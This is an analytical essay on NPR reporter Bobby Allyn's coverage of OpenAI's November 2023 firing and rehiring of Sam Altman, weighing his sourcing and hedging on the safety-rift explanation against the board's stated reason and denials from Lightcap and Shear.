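# Bobby Allyn's NPR coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

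## Bobby Allyn, OpenAI and the five days of November 2023

Bobby Allyn covers technology companies for NPR, the American public radio network. In November 2023 he reported on the crisis at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the co-founder and chief executive, and gave almost no explanation. By the following Tuesday night OpenAI had agreed to take him back, after nearly all of its staff threatened to leave.

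People asked from the first evening why the board had fired Altman. One explanation that spread quickly was that the directors thought he was rushing powerful products to market and neglecting AI safety, though the board had not said this. AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including misuse of current systems and loss of human control over very capable ones. Allyn heard this account of the firing from his sources and reported it in four pieces between 18 and 24 November, more cautiously in some places than in others.

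At the time, Allyn was a business reporter in San Francisco and had come there from Washington, where he covered politics and breaking national news, according to an older version of his NPR staff biography, *Bobby Allyn*. NPR's hosts introduced him on air as a "tech correspondent". He has since moved to Los Angeles, and the current version of the biography lists among his subjects Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter and the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos.

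### A nonprofit in charge of a business

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit has no shareholders, which suited founders who wanted to work without pressure for a financial return. But it also left OpenAI with nothing to offer investors, and large AI models need enormous amounts of computing power. Allyn (2023) reports in *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* that the problem became acute in 2018, when Musk quit the board, cutting off an important source of money, and OpenAI's leaders began to grasp what the computing would cost.

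In 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company, a commercial arm in which outsiders could invest and earn a return up to a fixed limit. With a hypothetical limit of ten times the stake, an investor who put in $1 million could take out at most $10 million. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI chose the cap because it needed very large sums but did not want the people who supplied them to have an unlimited interest in profit.

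The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's departure, it described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out, so a board that wants to fire a successful chief executive has to consider their reaction. OpenAI's directors didn't answer to shareholders. Their duty was to the mission, and the independent directors held no equity. They could dismiss the chief executive of the whole company, including its commercial arm, without a vote by anyone outside the board. Altman had helped create this arrangement, and Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* pointed out that he drew up the 2019 restructuring himself.

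Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had committed $13 billion, Allyn reported, but had no seat on the board. His NPR colleague Dara Kerr put Microsoft's stake at 49% in a broadcast of 20 November, *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave over CEO Sam Altman's firing*. The stake must have been in the commercial arm, since nobody can own part of a nonprofit, and it gave Microsoft no say over who ran the company. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had been the only person on both companies' boards until he stepped down from OpenAI's in March 2023.

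Some of this has since changed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and its investors now hold ordinary stock, but the nonprofit still controls it. A public benefit corporation must pursue a stated mission alongside profit.

### The directors and their statement

OpenAI's board had six members on the morning of 17 November. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur and an adjunct scientist at the policy research institute RAND, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had been bigger at the start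 of the year, before Hoffman left and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, stepped down to run for president.

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman. OpenAI's announcement gave no vote count, but it named these four as the remaining directors. Allyn later reported how two of them had voted. He said in a broadcast on 22 November, *With Sam Altman back as CEO, what's next for OpenAI* (Allyn, 2023), that Sutskever had voted to push Altman out and then changed his mind. Two days later he wrote that D'Angelo had also voted to remove Altman. OpenAI's announcement also said that most of its directors were independent, which was true of the remaining four but not of the original six, of whom exactly half were independent.

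The board gave its reasons for firing Altman in two sentences. A review had led it to conclude that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities, and it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". The board gave no examples and no hint of what Altman had failed to be candid about, and OpenAI declined to answer when the Associated Press asked. Axios obtained an internal memo whose author ruled out "malfeasance" and attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications", which narrows the possible reasons a little but hardly explains the decision.

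The announcement does not give AI safety as a reason for removing the chief executive. The word "safety" occurs twice, both times in a list of the functions that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, already led. The announcement comes closest to a safety motive where the board restates its commitment to AGI that benefits everyone and its duty to preserve the principles of OpenAI's charter. A reader who already suspected a quarrel over safety could find support in those lines, but a board with that mission might have written them whatever its reason for the removal.

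### From the firing to the agreement

OpenAI is in San Francisco, three hours behind the East Coast, and two of the main announcements came late at night, so accounts can give different dates for the same event.

- Friday 17 November: At noon, by Brockman's account, Altman joined a video call with all the directors except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Brockman learned in a separate call soon afterwards that he was off the board, as O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported. The board named Murati interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay on as president. He resigned within hours.
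- Saturday 18 November: News organisations reported that Altman was discussing a return. Allyn gave his first account on air, in Allyn (2023), in *Chat GPT-maker Open AI fires founder Sam Altman*.
- Sunday 19 November: The talks failed, and OpenAI replaced its interim chief after two days, a change that The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023) dated to the Sunday. The new one was Emmett Shear, co-founder and former head of the video-streaming site Twitch.
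- Monday 20 November: Just before 3 a.m. Eastern time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, as Allyn wrote later that day in Allyn (2023), in *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft*. In California it was still Sunday. Over the same night and day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned.
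- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, which O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, covered for the Associated Press. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter's board, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay.
- Wednesday 22 November: Most of the country woke to the news. The parties still had details to settle, and it was in a later post that OpenAI published Altman's message confirming his return, with Murati back in her old job and Sutskever off the board.

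The crisis lasted four or five days, depending on how one counts. Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023) gives four. Kerr's web report on the reinstatement, *OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman as its chief executive* (2023), describes five days of drama, which is right if Friday and Tuesday both count.

### Who reported it for NPR

NPR supplies programmes and articles to local stations across the United States, which republish them on their own websites. A single NPR story can therefore appear in many places, sometimes without its reporter's name, so it is easy to credit the wrong person.

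| Date | Item | Reporter |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Web story on the firing | O'Brien, Associated Press |
| 18 November | Broadcast conversation with Scott Detrow on the firing | Allyn |
| 20 November | Web article on Microsoft's offer | Allyn |
| 20 November | Broadcast conversation with Ari Shapiro on the employee letter | Kerr |
| 22 November | Web report of the reinstatement | Kerr, with a contribution from Allyn |
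| 22 November | Broadcast conversation with Ari Shapiro on Altman's return | Allyn |
| 24 November | Web article on OpenAI's origins and structure | Allyn |

Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote the 17 November story that Michigan Public ran as *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman for lack of candor with company* (2023), with an NPR copyright line and no byline. Fortune published nearly the same text the next morning, including the quotations from two industry analysts, and credited it to O'Brien and the Associated Press. O'Brien is also credited with what seems to be an earlier version, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman, the face of the AI boom*. The NPR copy even mentions that the Associated Press has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which NPR would have had no reason to disclose in its own reporting. Nothing in the story, including its 2018 date for OpenAI's commercial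 arm, therefore counts for or against Allyn. OpenAI gives the date as 2019, but both may be right, since O'Brien was referring to the year OpenAI incorporated the business and OpenAI to the year it restructured.

Kerr's report of the reinstatement draws on Allyn's work and credits him in its last line. Its sentences about Brockman's move to Microsoft and ChatGPT's effect on the industry repeat Allyn's article of 20 November almost word for word. The reason it gives for the firing is also close to his. Allyn had written of "an apparent rift over balancing AI safety" with the push to release new tools, and Kerr wrote of "apparent differences" over the same balance. On air the day Allyn's article appeared, Kerr had told listeners that the reason was still pretty much unknown. The two reports should therefore probably count as one piece of evidence that safety lay behind the firing.

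Allyn's two broadcasts are host-reporter conversations, in which a programme host questions one of the network's own reporters, usually for a few minutes, about what he has gathered. Detrow, for instance, asked Allyn who Altman was, why the board had pushed him out and what his removal meant for OpenAI. The form suits a fast-moving story because the network can put a reporter on air before anyone has recorded an interview, but the audience gets the sources only through the reporter. Neither of Allyn's conversations includes an outside voice, whereas Kerr's includes a clip of Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, saying how hard it was to know the board's motive.

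NPR warns that a contractor makes its transcripts of these conversations on a rush deadline, that it may revise them later, and that the audio is the authoritative record. In the transcript of 18 November, Allyn quotes the board as saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communication with the board of directors". The board had written "communications" and "the board", without "of directors". Perhaps Allyn misread the line or the transcriber misheard him. That slip is unimportant, but the exact wording matters more in Allyn's caveat, in the same broadcast, that he had "not confirmed" that the disagreement over safety led to the firing.

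## 18 to 20 November: the firing and Microsoft's offer to Altman

Allyn first spoke about the firing on air the day after it happened, in a conversation with Scott Detrow. The website of WFDD, a North Carolina public radio station, lists the time of the conversation as 6:01 p.m. on Saturday 18 November.

Detrow asked what was known about why the board had pushed Altman out. Allyn quoted the board's statement, noted that it lacked details, and said the firing had surprised investors, employees and Altman himself. He said what Altman had done wrong was "something we just can't answer right now". But he had heard "from the same sources" that Altman and the board had disagreed, shortly before the firing, over how to balance keeping OpenAI's products safe against releasing them as fast as possible. Allyn said Altman wanted to keep putting out more powerful tools, and some directors worried that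 he was playing down the risk to society.

Allyn's phrase "the same sources" is puzzling because he hasn't mentioned any sources earlier in the printed transcript. NPR may have cut a sentence that introduced them, or Allyn may have forgotten that he hadn't introduced them. He most likely meant the people who told him how surprised the investors and employees were, which he had reported a few sentences earlier. Those people may have been investors or employees rather than directors, but this is a guess. Listeners couldn't tell how many sources Allyn had or whether any of them could have known what the directors were thinking.

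Allyn told listeners, "I have not confirmed that that particular disagreement is what triggered his firing," though he added that it was "the chatter of the tech industry". He had sources for a quarrel over safety, but only talk for the idea that it led to the firing. He ended by promising to come back once "we figure out what really led to his firing". This was careful reporting for a conversation of a few minutes, on a day when almost nobody outside the board knew the reason.

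### What was public by Saturday evening

Bloomberg had already published the safety explanation on Friday 17 November. Its article *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023) described clashes between Altman and board members, especially Sutskever, over how quickly to develop generative AI, how to sell it and how to limit its harm to the public. Bloomberg attributed this account to one unnamed source, "a person with direct knowledge of the matter". Allyn's sources may have been independent of that person or may have been repeating what they had read.

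Bloomberg reported a second grievance, which Allyn left out on both Saturday and Monday. Altman was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a new company to make AI chips, and was seeking investment from the Japanese investor Masayoshi Son for another company to make AI devices. Sutskever and his allies on the board disliked Altman's use of OpenAI's name to raise money, and feared that the new businesses might not have OpenAI's form of governance. This complaint fits the words "not consistently candid" at least as well as a quarrel about release dates does. Casey Newton made a similar point on 20 November in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. He saw an obvious conflict between a mission of cautious development and a chip company that might speed AI up, regardless of what Altman had told the board about it.

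Other outlets hedged on Saturday much as Allyn did. According to Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023), the full story was still unknown, but the root of the conflict "appears to lie in" disagreements over Altman's rush to popularize and commercialize the technology. Axios credited Bloomberg for its account of how the board had split, so its article adds little independent support. Fortune (2023) called the cause "still unclear" and described tension over OpenAI's nonprofit origins as "one leading early theory".

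There was also evidence on the other side by then. On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent staff the memo that blamed the firing on a breakdown in communication. He said he could "definitively" rule out malfeasance and "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed the memo in full, and Tong (2023) reported it for Reuters in *OpenAI CEO's ouster was over "breakdown of communications," not "malfeasance"*.

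Allyn did not mention the memo on air. DP Tribune's *OpenAI exec addresses CEO Sam Altman's firing in note to employees* (2023) is timestamped 3:20 p.m. Eastern, more than two and a half hours before the time on WFDD's page. NPR may have recorded the conversation earlier in the afternoon, in which case Allyn could easily not have seen the memo.

Lightcap's memo weakens the safety explanation but doesn't rule it out. Lightcap was not a director, and he wrote that he and his colleagues were still talking to the board "to try to better understand the reasons", which seems inconsistent with "definitively". He was also trying to calm frightened staff. "Safety practices" would cover a botched test or a dangerous product, but perhaps not a director's unease about the general pace of releases. Two people who disagree about risk can also stop telling each other things, so Allyn's sources could have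 been right about the quarrel even if Lightcap was right about the decision. Still, a senior executive had denied the safety explanation in writing, and that denial needed to be reported alongside the rumour.

### Monday's article

Allyn's next report was the web article of 20 November on Microsoft's offer to Altman. He seems to have produced nothing else on OpenAI between the 17th and the 21st. The New York station WNYC's dated list of his NPR items shows him covering Osama bin Laden videos on TikTok and advertisers leaving X on the Friday of the firing. The list omits his article of 24 November, so it could be missing other items too. After Microsoft's announcement, the host Michel Martin interviewed David Kiron of MIT Sloan Management Review for NPR's *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*. She introduced the firing as a likely sign of a wider "culture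 war" over AI, and Kiron discussed that wider argument rather than the board's reasons.

In the article's second sentence, Allyn wrote that Altman's move followed his "abrupt ouster from OpenAI by its board of directors over an apparent rift" about balancing AI safety with the push to release powerful new tools. Further down, he wrote that "fissures started to form" when some directors became concerned that Altman wanted to push out products and "feverishly sign up customers without fully reckoning with the risks".

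| | 18 November, on air | 20 November, on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and the board disagreed over safety and speed | Heard from unnamed sources | "An apparent rift", no source |
| Some directors worried about the risks | Allyn's explanation of what he had heard | Stated as fact, no source |
| The disagreement led to the firing | "Not confirmed" | The board removed Altman "over" the rift |
| The board's own stated reason | Quoted | Left out |

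On Saturday Allyn had sources for the rift but no confirmation that it caused the firing. On Monday the only hedge he kept was the word "apparent", and he applied it to the rift instead of the cause, which he wrote as though he had established it. "Apparent" can also be read as covering the whole phrase, and Allyn may have meant it that way. But a reader who had missed the broadcast would think that the board fired Altman over safety, with a little doubt about how deep the disagreement went.

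I think the last row of the table matters more than the choice of adjective. Allyn's article didn't mention that the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, which was the only reason the directors had given publicly. Readers therefore had nothing to compare the safety explanation with.

Allyn may have learned more over the weekend that made him more certain, though he cited nothing new. Other reporters, including Kerr, were still cautious that Monday. In *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, Jones (2023) called the safety explanation "a theory" and said the exact reasons were unclear.

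In *Looking back at the transformative first year of ChatGPT*, broadcast on 30 November, Allyn told the host Mary Louise Kelly that "people close to the company" said the firing was over Altman "maybe releasing products into the world too quickly". In his first broadcast, Allyn had cited sources only for the quarrel, but here he also cited them for the cause of the firing. His article ten days earlier had made the claim without attributing it to sources.

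### Shear's denial

On Monday the new interim chief executive contradicted the safety explanation in a long message on X (Shear, 2023). He posted it at 4:01 a.m. Eastern time, about an hour after Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman. Shear wrote that he had checked the reasoning before he took the job, and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that its reasoning was "completely different from that", but did not say what it was.

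Shear heard this from the directors, so in one respect his post is better evidence than Lightcap's memo. But he had accepted the job after a few hours' thought and had been in it for only a day. He also had customers and a rebellious staff to reassure, and in the next sentence he wrote that he would not have been "crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. The word "specific" would rule out a fight over one product or one test, but might not rule out a long-running loss of trust in which safety played a part. "Completely different" is harder to reconcile with that reading. Taken at face value, the post is strong evidence against the version in Allyn's article, where the board acted over a rift about safety, and weaker evidence against the version in his first broadcast, where there had been such a rift but nobody had confirmed that it mattered.

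Allyn may well have finished his article before he saw Shear's denial, so it would be unfair to say that he ignored it. The copy on the site of OPB, an Oregon station, is marked 3:41 p.m. with no time zone. Even if that means Greenwich time, the earliest plausible reading, it is more than six and a half hours after Shear's post. But stations often post NPR articles late, and Allyn probably wrote this one early in the morning. He mentioned investors who wanted Altman back but left out the employee letter, which Kerr said 500 people had signed overnight. NPR did not add the denial to the copies on the Michigan and Oregon stations' sites, though. Timing also does not explain the omission of Lightcap's memo, which had been public for two days.

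What Allyn did write about Shear pointed readers towards the safety explanation. He described him as "vocal about the potential societal dangers of advanced AI", and that was accurate. As WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported, Shear had put the odds of a massive AI-related disaster at between 5% and 50% in a July podcast, and in September had argued for slowing development from a speed of 10 to "a 1-2". A reader who has just learned that the board fell out with Altman over risk will naturally suppose that it chose Shear for his caution. Perhaps it did. But Shear's first public message as chief executive was in favour of selling the products. (Allyn also dated Shear's departure from Twitch to the previous year. Shear wrote that he had resigned because of the birth of a son who was now nine months old, so it was probably in 2023.)

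### "Sort of an arm of Microsoft"

On Saturday Allyn told Detrow that OpenAI was "now sort of an arm of Microsoft", citing Microsoft's $13 billion investment. He also said Altman's departure would not make Microsoft back away. This fairly summarized the company's statement from the day before, which said Microsoft "remains committed to Mira and their team", according to the Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public.

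The first remark was misleading, even with "sort of" in front of it. A parent company would usually know beforehand that its arm was going to fire the chief executive. Bloomberg had already reported on Friday, citing someone with direct knowledge of Nadella's thinking, that he was "blindsided" and furious. Microsoft's power over OpenAI came instead from providing money OpenAI needed and the computers that ran its models. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), a timeline of the weekend, cited a Forbes report that investors hoped to enlist Microsoft in threatening to withhold computing power unless Altman came back.

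Allyn dropped the phrase on Monday. He quoted Nadella's promise to give Altman and Brockman's new team "the resources needed for their success", but left out that Nadella also said in the same announcement that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. Robison (2023) reported both parts for Fortune at 3:46 a.m. Microsoft was keeping its investment in OpenAI and hiring Altman, so it stood to do fairly well whichever side won.

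Allyn added that OpenAI "is said to have been working on" a deal that would value it at nearly $90 billion, which was now in limbo. He didn't explain that the deal was a sale of shares employees already held, so a reader might take it for a new investment in the company. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* put the sale at up to $1 billion of stock, with the investment firm Thrive Capital leading the purchase at a valuation of $86 billion. The firing therefore threatened the employees' own money, which gave many of them a reason besides loyalty to want Altman back.

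Nadella spoke about governance later in the day, probably too late for Allyn's article. In an interview that CNBC (2023) scheduled for its 5 p.m. programme, he said it was "very clear that something has to change around the governance" of OpenAI and that Microsoft would take this up with the board (NBC New York, 2023). According to Jones, he told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and that Microsoft would "definitely want some governance changes", but he did not say whether he wanted a seat on the board. Nadella headed OpenAI's largest investor, but three days after the firing he said he did not know what Altman had done to lose his job, beyond the "breakdown in communications" described in Lightcap's memo, though Allyn had given a reason in the second sentence of his article.

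Bloomberg's interviewer asked Nadella whether Altman was now a Microsoft employee, and Nadella avoided the question. He said Altman was working with Microsoft wherever he was, and seemed open to Altman returning to OpenAI. NPR had published Allyn's article that day under the headline "Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft".

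## 22 to 24 November: Altman's return and the explanation from OpenAI's structure

OpenAI had already agreed to take Altman back when Allyn next spoke on air, on Wednesday 22 November. The host, Ari Shapiro, asked him why that didn't settle the matter. "Well, we don't know why Altman was ousted in the first place," Allyn replied. He quoted the board's complaint about candour, which he had left out of Monday's article, and said the directors had never elaborated on it. He called the reason for the removal "really murky" and did not mention safety, although on Monday he had written that the board removed Altman over an apparent rift about it.

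Allyn hoped an investigation might provide some clarity. He said that Altman, as part of his return, had agreed to let an outside firm look into his leadership of OpenAI. Shear had already promised on Monday, before the deal, to hire an independent investigator who would report within 30 days, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated*. Gizmodo wondered what there was to investigate, since the directors could presumably just say publicly what the problem was.

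Allyn was more definite about why Altman came back. He said the employees' threat to quit had "spooked the board", though he cited no source for what the directors felt. The threat surely mattered, but it didn't work at once. Nearly everyone had signed the letter by the end of Monday, and the directors were still prepared to find out whether staff would really leave, according to a Financial Times report that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. By then investors were also looking into legal action and Nadella was backing Altman wherever he ended up. The board gave way about a day later.

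Shapiro asked whether OpenAI's unusual business model had contributed to the chaos. Allyn said it had "played a major part". He said adding the commercial arm had created "two tribes", the nonprofit idealists and the "race-to-the-finish-line techies", and he put Altman among the techies. He said the idealists were frustrated because they thought the company had abandoned its founding principles. That complaint could include safety, but it could equally be about profit or Microsoft's influence.

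OpenAI's structure could explain why people there were at odds, and why four directors were able to fire the chief executive, without explaining what made them do it that Friday. It is therefore consistent to call the structure a major part of the cause and still say that nobody knows the cause.

### The article of 24 November

Allyn developed this answer into a web article two days later. The firing "did not come out of nowhere", Allyn wrote, and he traced it to the way OpenAI was set up. He started from the cost of computing, which had led OpenAI to add a commercial arm while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The rest of his argument runs roughly like this:

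1. Two camps formed. One believed in serving humanity rather than shareholders, and the other wanted to use investors' money to release products as fast as possible and corner a market.
2. ChatGPT's success brought in much more money from Microsoft, but the directors kept control.
3. Altman and some of the directors came into conflict over how quickly to sell products, and the directors had the power to remove him.

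This argument is solid on the history and the legal powers but weaker on the camps and the conflict, for which Allyn relied on his sources. The structure also can't explain the timing by itself, because it had been in place since 2019. ChatGPT is the only thing in Allyn's account that could have turned a four-year-old tension into a crisis.

"Sources close to the discussions" told Allyn that Altman had been at odds with board members over "the hasty commercialization of OpenAI products". The directors wondered whether he was taking the risks seriously enough or just trying to keep OpenAI ahead of its competitors. This account was more careful than Monday's article because Allyn attributed the quarrel to sources, repeated that the board had not explained itself, and did not say outright that the quarrel caused the firing. But he used "hasty", the critics' judgement, in his own voice. He also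 didn't say which discussions his sources were close to, or whether any source spoke for a director.

Allyn left out a more specific quarrel. The New York Times had reported that Altman tried to get Helen Toner off the board in the weeks before the firing, as Gizmodo noted just after the deal. Toner had published an academic paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. She and Sutskever reportedly took the attempt as evidence that Altman did not have OpenAI's best interests at heart, according to CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). The dispute involved safety, since the paper dealt with the risks of AI, but it was also a fight over who sat on the board. Such a fight is easier to connect with a complaint about candour than a disagreement over release dates is.

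### The former employees' letter

Allyn's other evidence was an anonymous letter to the board, dated 21 November, from people who described themselves as former OpenAI employees. He summarised it as asking the board to examine whether Altman was putting products and fundraising ahead of the nonprofit's mission, and quoted its closing appeal to resist "the pressures of profit-driven interests".

Gizmodo printed the whole letter. The writers mainly accuse Altman and Brockman of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". They allege, for example, that Altman told researchers to delay reporting progress on secret projects, and that he had staff investigate employees, including Sutskever, without management's knowledge. They ask the board to widen Shear's investigation to cover everything Altman had done since August 2018. They also complain about the move towards profit and say that OpenAI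 pushed many people out to make it possible, but they never use the word "safety".

Allyn told readers that former employees had written the letter, without warning that it might not be genuine. Musk, who had a long feud with Altman, had drawn attention to it on X, and Gizmodo warned that there was no evidence it was real and that it "may well be a hoax". Even if the letter was genuine, it supported the board's stated reason, a lack of candour, at least as well as Allyn's argument about structure.

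### Disinformation, jobs and impersonation

An explanation based on one camp's fear of AI needs to say what that camp feared. Allyn gave this one sentence, which listed disinformation, massive job loss and "human impersonation exploited by bad actors". These are all cases in which people misuse AI or the economy adjusts badly to it. He did not mention that people might lose control of a very capable system, which would then pursue aims they had not given it and could not correct.

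Sutskever was working on this danger. In July 2023, he and his colleague Jan Leike published OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team to study it. They wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to keep it from "going rogue". OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The risks Allyn lists are roughly those the post leaves to other work at OpenAI, such as disinformation and economic disruption.

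The day after the firing, Mollman (2023) had already described Sutskever's worry about superintelligence in Fortune, in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*. In Platformer, Casey Newton connected that worry with GPTs, the custom chatbots OpenAI had announced at its developer conference on 6 November. Newton called them a first step towards agents, which can coordinate more complex tasks. He wrote that agents are a top concern of safety researchers and that the release reportedly infuriated Sutskever.

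Allyn mentions AGI only when discussing OpenAI's charter. He describes it as "a type of AI superintelligence" that, according to the charter, will not "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This is wrong in two ways. First, the charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, and Sutskever and Leike explicitly distinguished the two. Second, the charter's commitment concerns what people do with the technology. OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

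The passage headed "Long-term safety" would have helped Allyn more. In it, OpenAI says it is worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A director who took that seriously could regard a rush to beat competitors as a breach of the mission. Allyn instead discussed the words about concentrating power and then Microsoft's dominance of its markets.

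Allyn's short list of familiar harms was reasonable for a news article aimed at a general audience, but his readers would have struggled to see why anyone would put a company worth nearly $90 billion at risk over disinformation. The decision is easier to understand if the person making it thinks the technology might kill everyone within a decade or two. However, nobody had shown that the directors voted out of fear of superintelligence, and Shear had denied that any specific safety disagreement was behind the firing.

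### Sutskever changes sides

Allyn's 24 November article never names Sutskever, though there was much more to report about him than Allyn had said on air two days earlier. In that broadcast, Allyn gave one sentence to Sutskever's vote and "about-face", and called his staying at OpenAI "a little awkward".

Sutskever himself had invited Altman to the Friday call. At a staff meeting soon after, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript obtained by The Information. He said it was neither. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he said, describing that mission as making sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity. He admitted to "a not ideal element" in how the board had done it, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's leadership shakeup could signal a shift in focus*. On Sunday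 night he told staff that Altman would definitely not return as chief executive, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.

By Monday, Sutskever had changed sides. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. He also signed the employee letter demanding that every director resign, himself included. The Irish Times reported that staff had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend.

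In his post, Ilya Sutskever apologised for the damage but did not say that he had been wrong about Altman, or what he had originally thought of him. He gave a fuller account only in later testimony. On a CAFE podcast, the technology journalist Kara Swisher guessed that he had realised he had handed power to Microsoft, and suspected that a recent partial demotion had made him unhappy. It was unclear whether he had led the effort to remove Altman. Karen Hao, who was covering OpenAI for The Atlantic, said in *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023) that he might have been "just the messenger".

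Sutskever's answer at the staff meeting was the strongest evidence available for Allyn's argument. It was better evidence than an anonymous letter because it came from a named director, who justified the decision by the nonprofit's mission within a day of making it. The answer had been public for about a week when Allyn wrote his article. It doesn't prove that safety was the reason, because Sutskever said nothing about the speed of releases or any particular danger.

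### The employee letter

In a letter quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the staff demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and resign. They also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone.

The employees got most of what they had demanded, but Altman and Brockman did not return to the board, Hurd did not join it and D'Angelo kept his seat. Allyn wrote that employees had "asked that a new board be assembled" and that one was. He noted that D'Angelo had stayed, but readers could not tell that this fell short of the employees' demands. On the day of the letter, Kerr had told NPR's listeners that employees wanted the entire board to resign.

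The number of signatures rose quickly. Kerr's count reached around 700 during Monday, and the Financial Times had counted 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. Allyn reported 702, or 91%, in his article of 24 November, so his number was about four days out of date. The difference hardly matters for judging the pressure on the board, but the higher count leaves 23 people who hadn't signed instead of 68.

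Allyn also left out the staff's argument, which was about the board's competence and its treatment of the company. According to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they said that executives had worked "around the clock" to find a solution, but that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief within two days. They accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission and alleged that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

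That last allegation, if true, shows the conflict in OpenAI's structure more clearly than anything in Allyn's article. A nonprofit whose duty is to humanity could in principle decide that humanity would be better off without its company. The allegation also makes "spooked" a less convincing account of the board's retreat, since a walkout would have been less likely to frighten directors who really believed this. The two sides had negotiated over Altman's return all weekend before the letter appeared, though Allyn wrote that the board "at first refused to entertain the possibility of Altman returning" until the letter.

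### Were there two camps?

Allyn was inconsistent about where Altman stood. On Wednesday he placed Altman in the camp that wanted to move faster. On Friday he reported that Altman had "tried to thread the needle" between the two camps and had found "something of a middle ground" by releasing new tools to small groups first and then to larger ones. If Altman led one camp, the directors fired an opponent, but if he was a go-between, the explanation also has to include what he did to lose their trust. Allyn raised that question by asking whether Altman had abandoned the founding principles, but did not answer it.

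Swisher rejected the division on CNN, saying "I think that's a false dichotomy" and that Altman talked about the problems of AI more than most people in technology did. Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?* presented her remark alongside Allyn's article. OpenAI's earlier post *Planning for AGI and beyond* had also used the phrase "false dichotomy", arguing that safety and capabilities often have to advance together and that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. On that view, a person can want faster progress for the sake of safety, though the view is also convenient for a company that sells the models.

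Swisher's point counts against putting Altman in the careless camp, as Allyn did on Wednesday, but it doesn't show there were no camps. A chief executive can talk about danger constantly and still release products faster than some of his colleagues would like. Swisher told CAFE that a nonprofit board overseeing a business was bound to produce tensions, and that Sutskever had sided with the directors who were most worried about AI. But she thought other things were involved too, including Altman's fundraising in the Gulf and his attempt to remove Toner.

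Allyn's version has decent support. The Information reported on the day of the firing that employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. According to CJR, Altman had written of "tribes" at the company in a 2019 email to staff. Hao, who interviewed ten current and former employees with her colleague Charlie Warzel, described almost the same sequence as Allyn: expensive computing, a commercial arm under a nonprofit, and two kinds of recruits.

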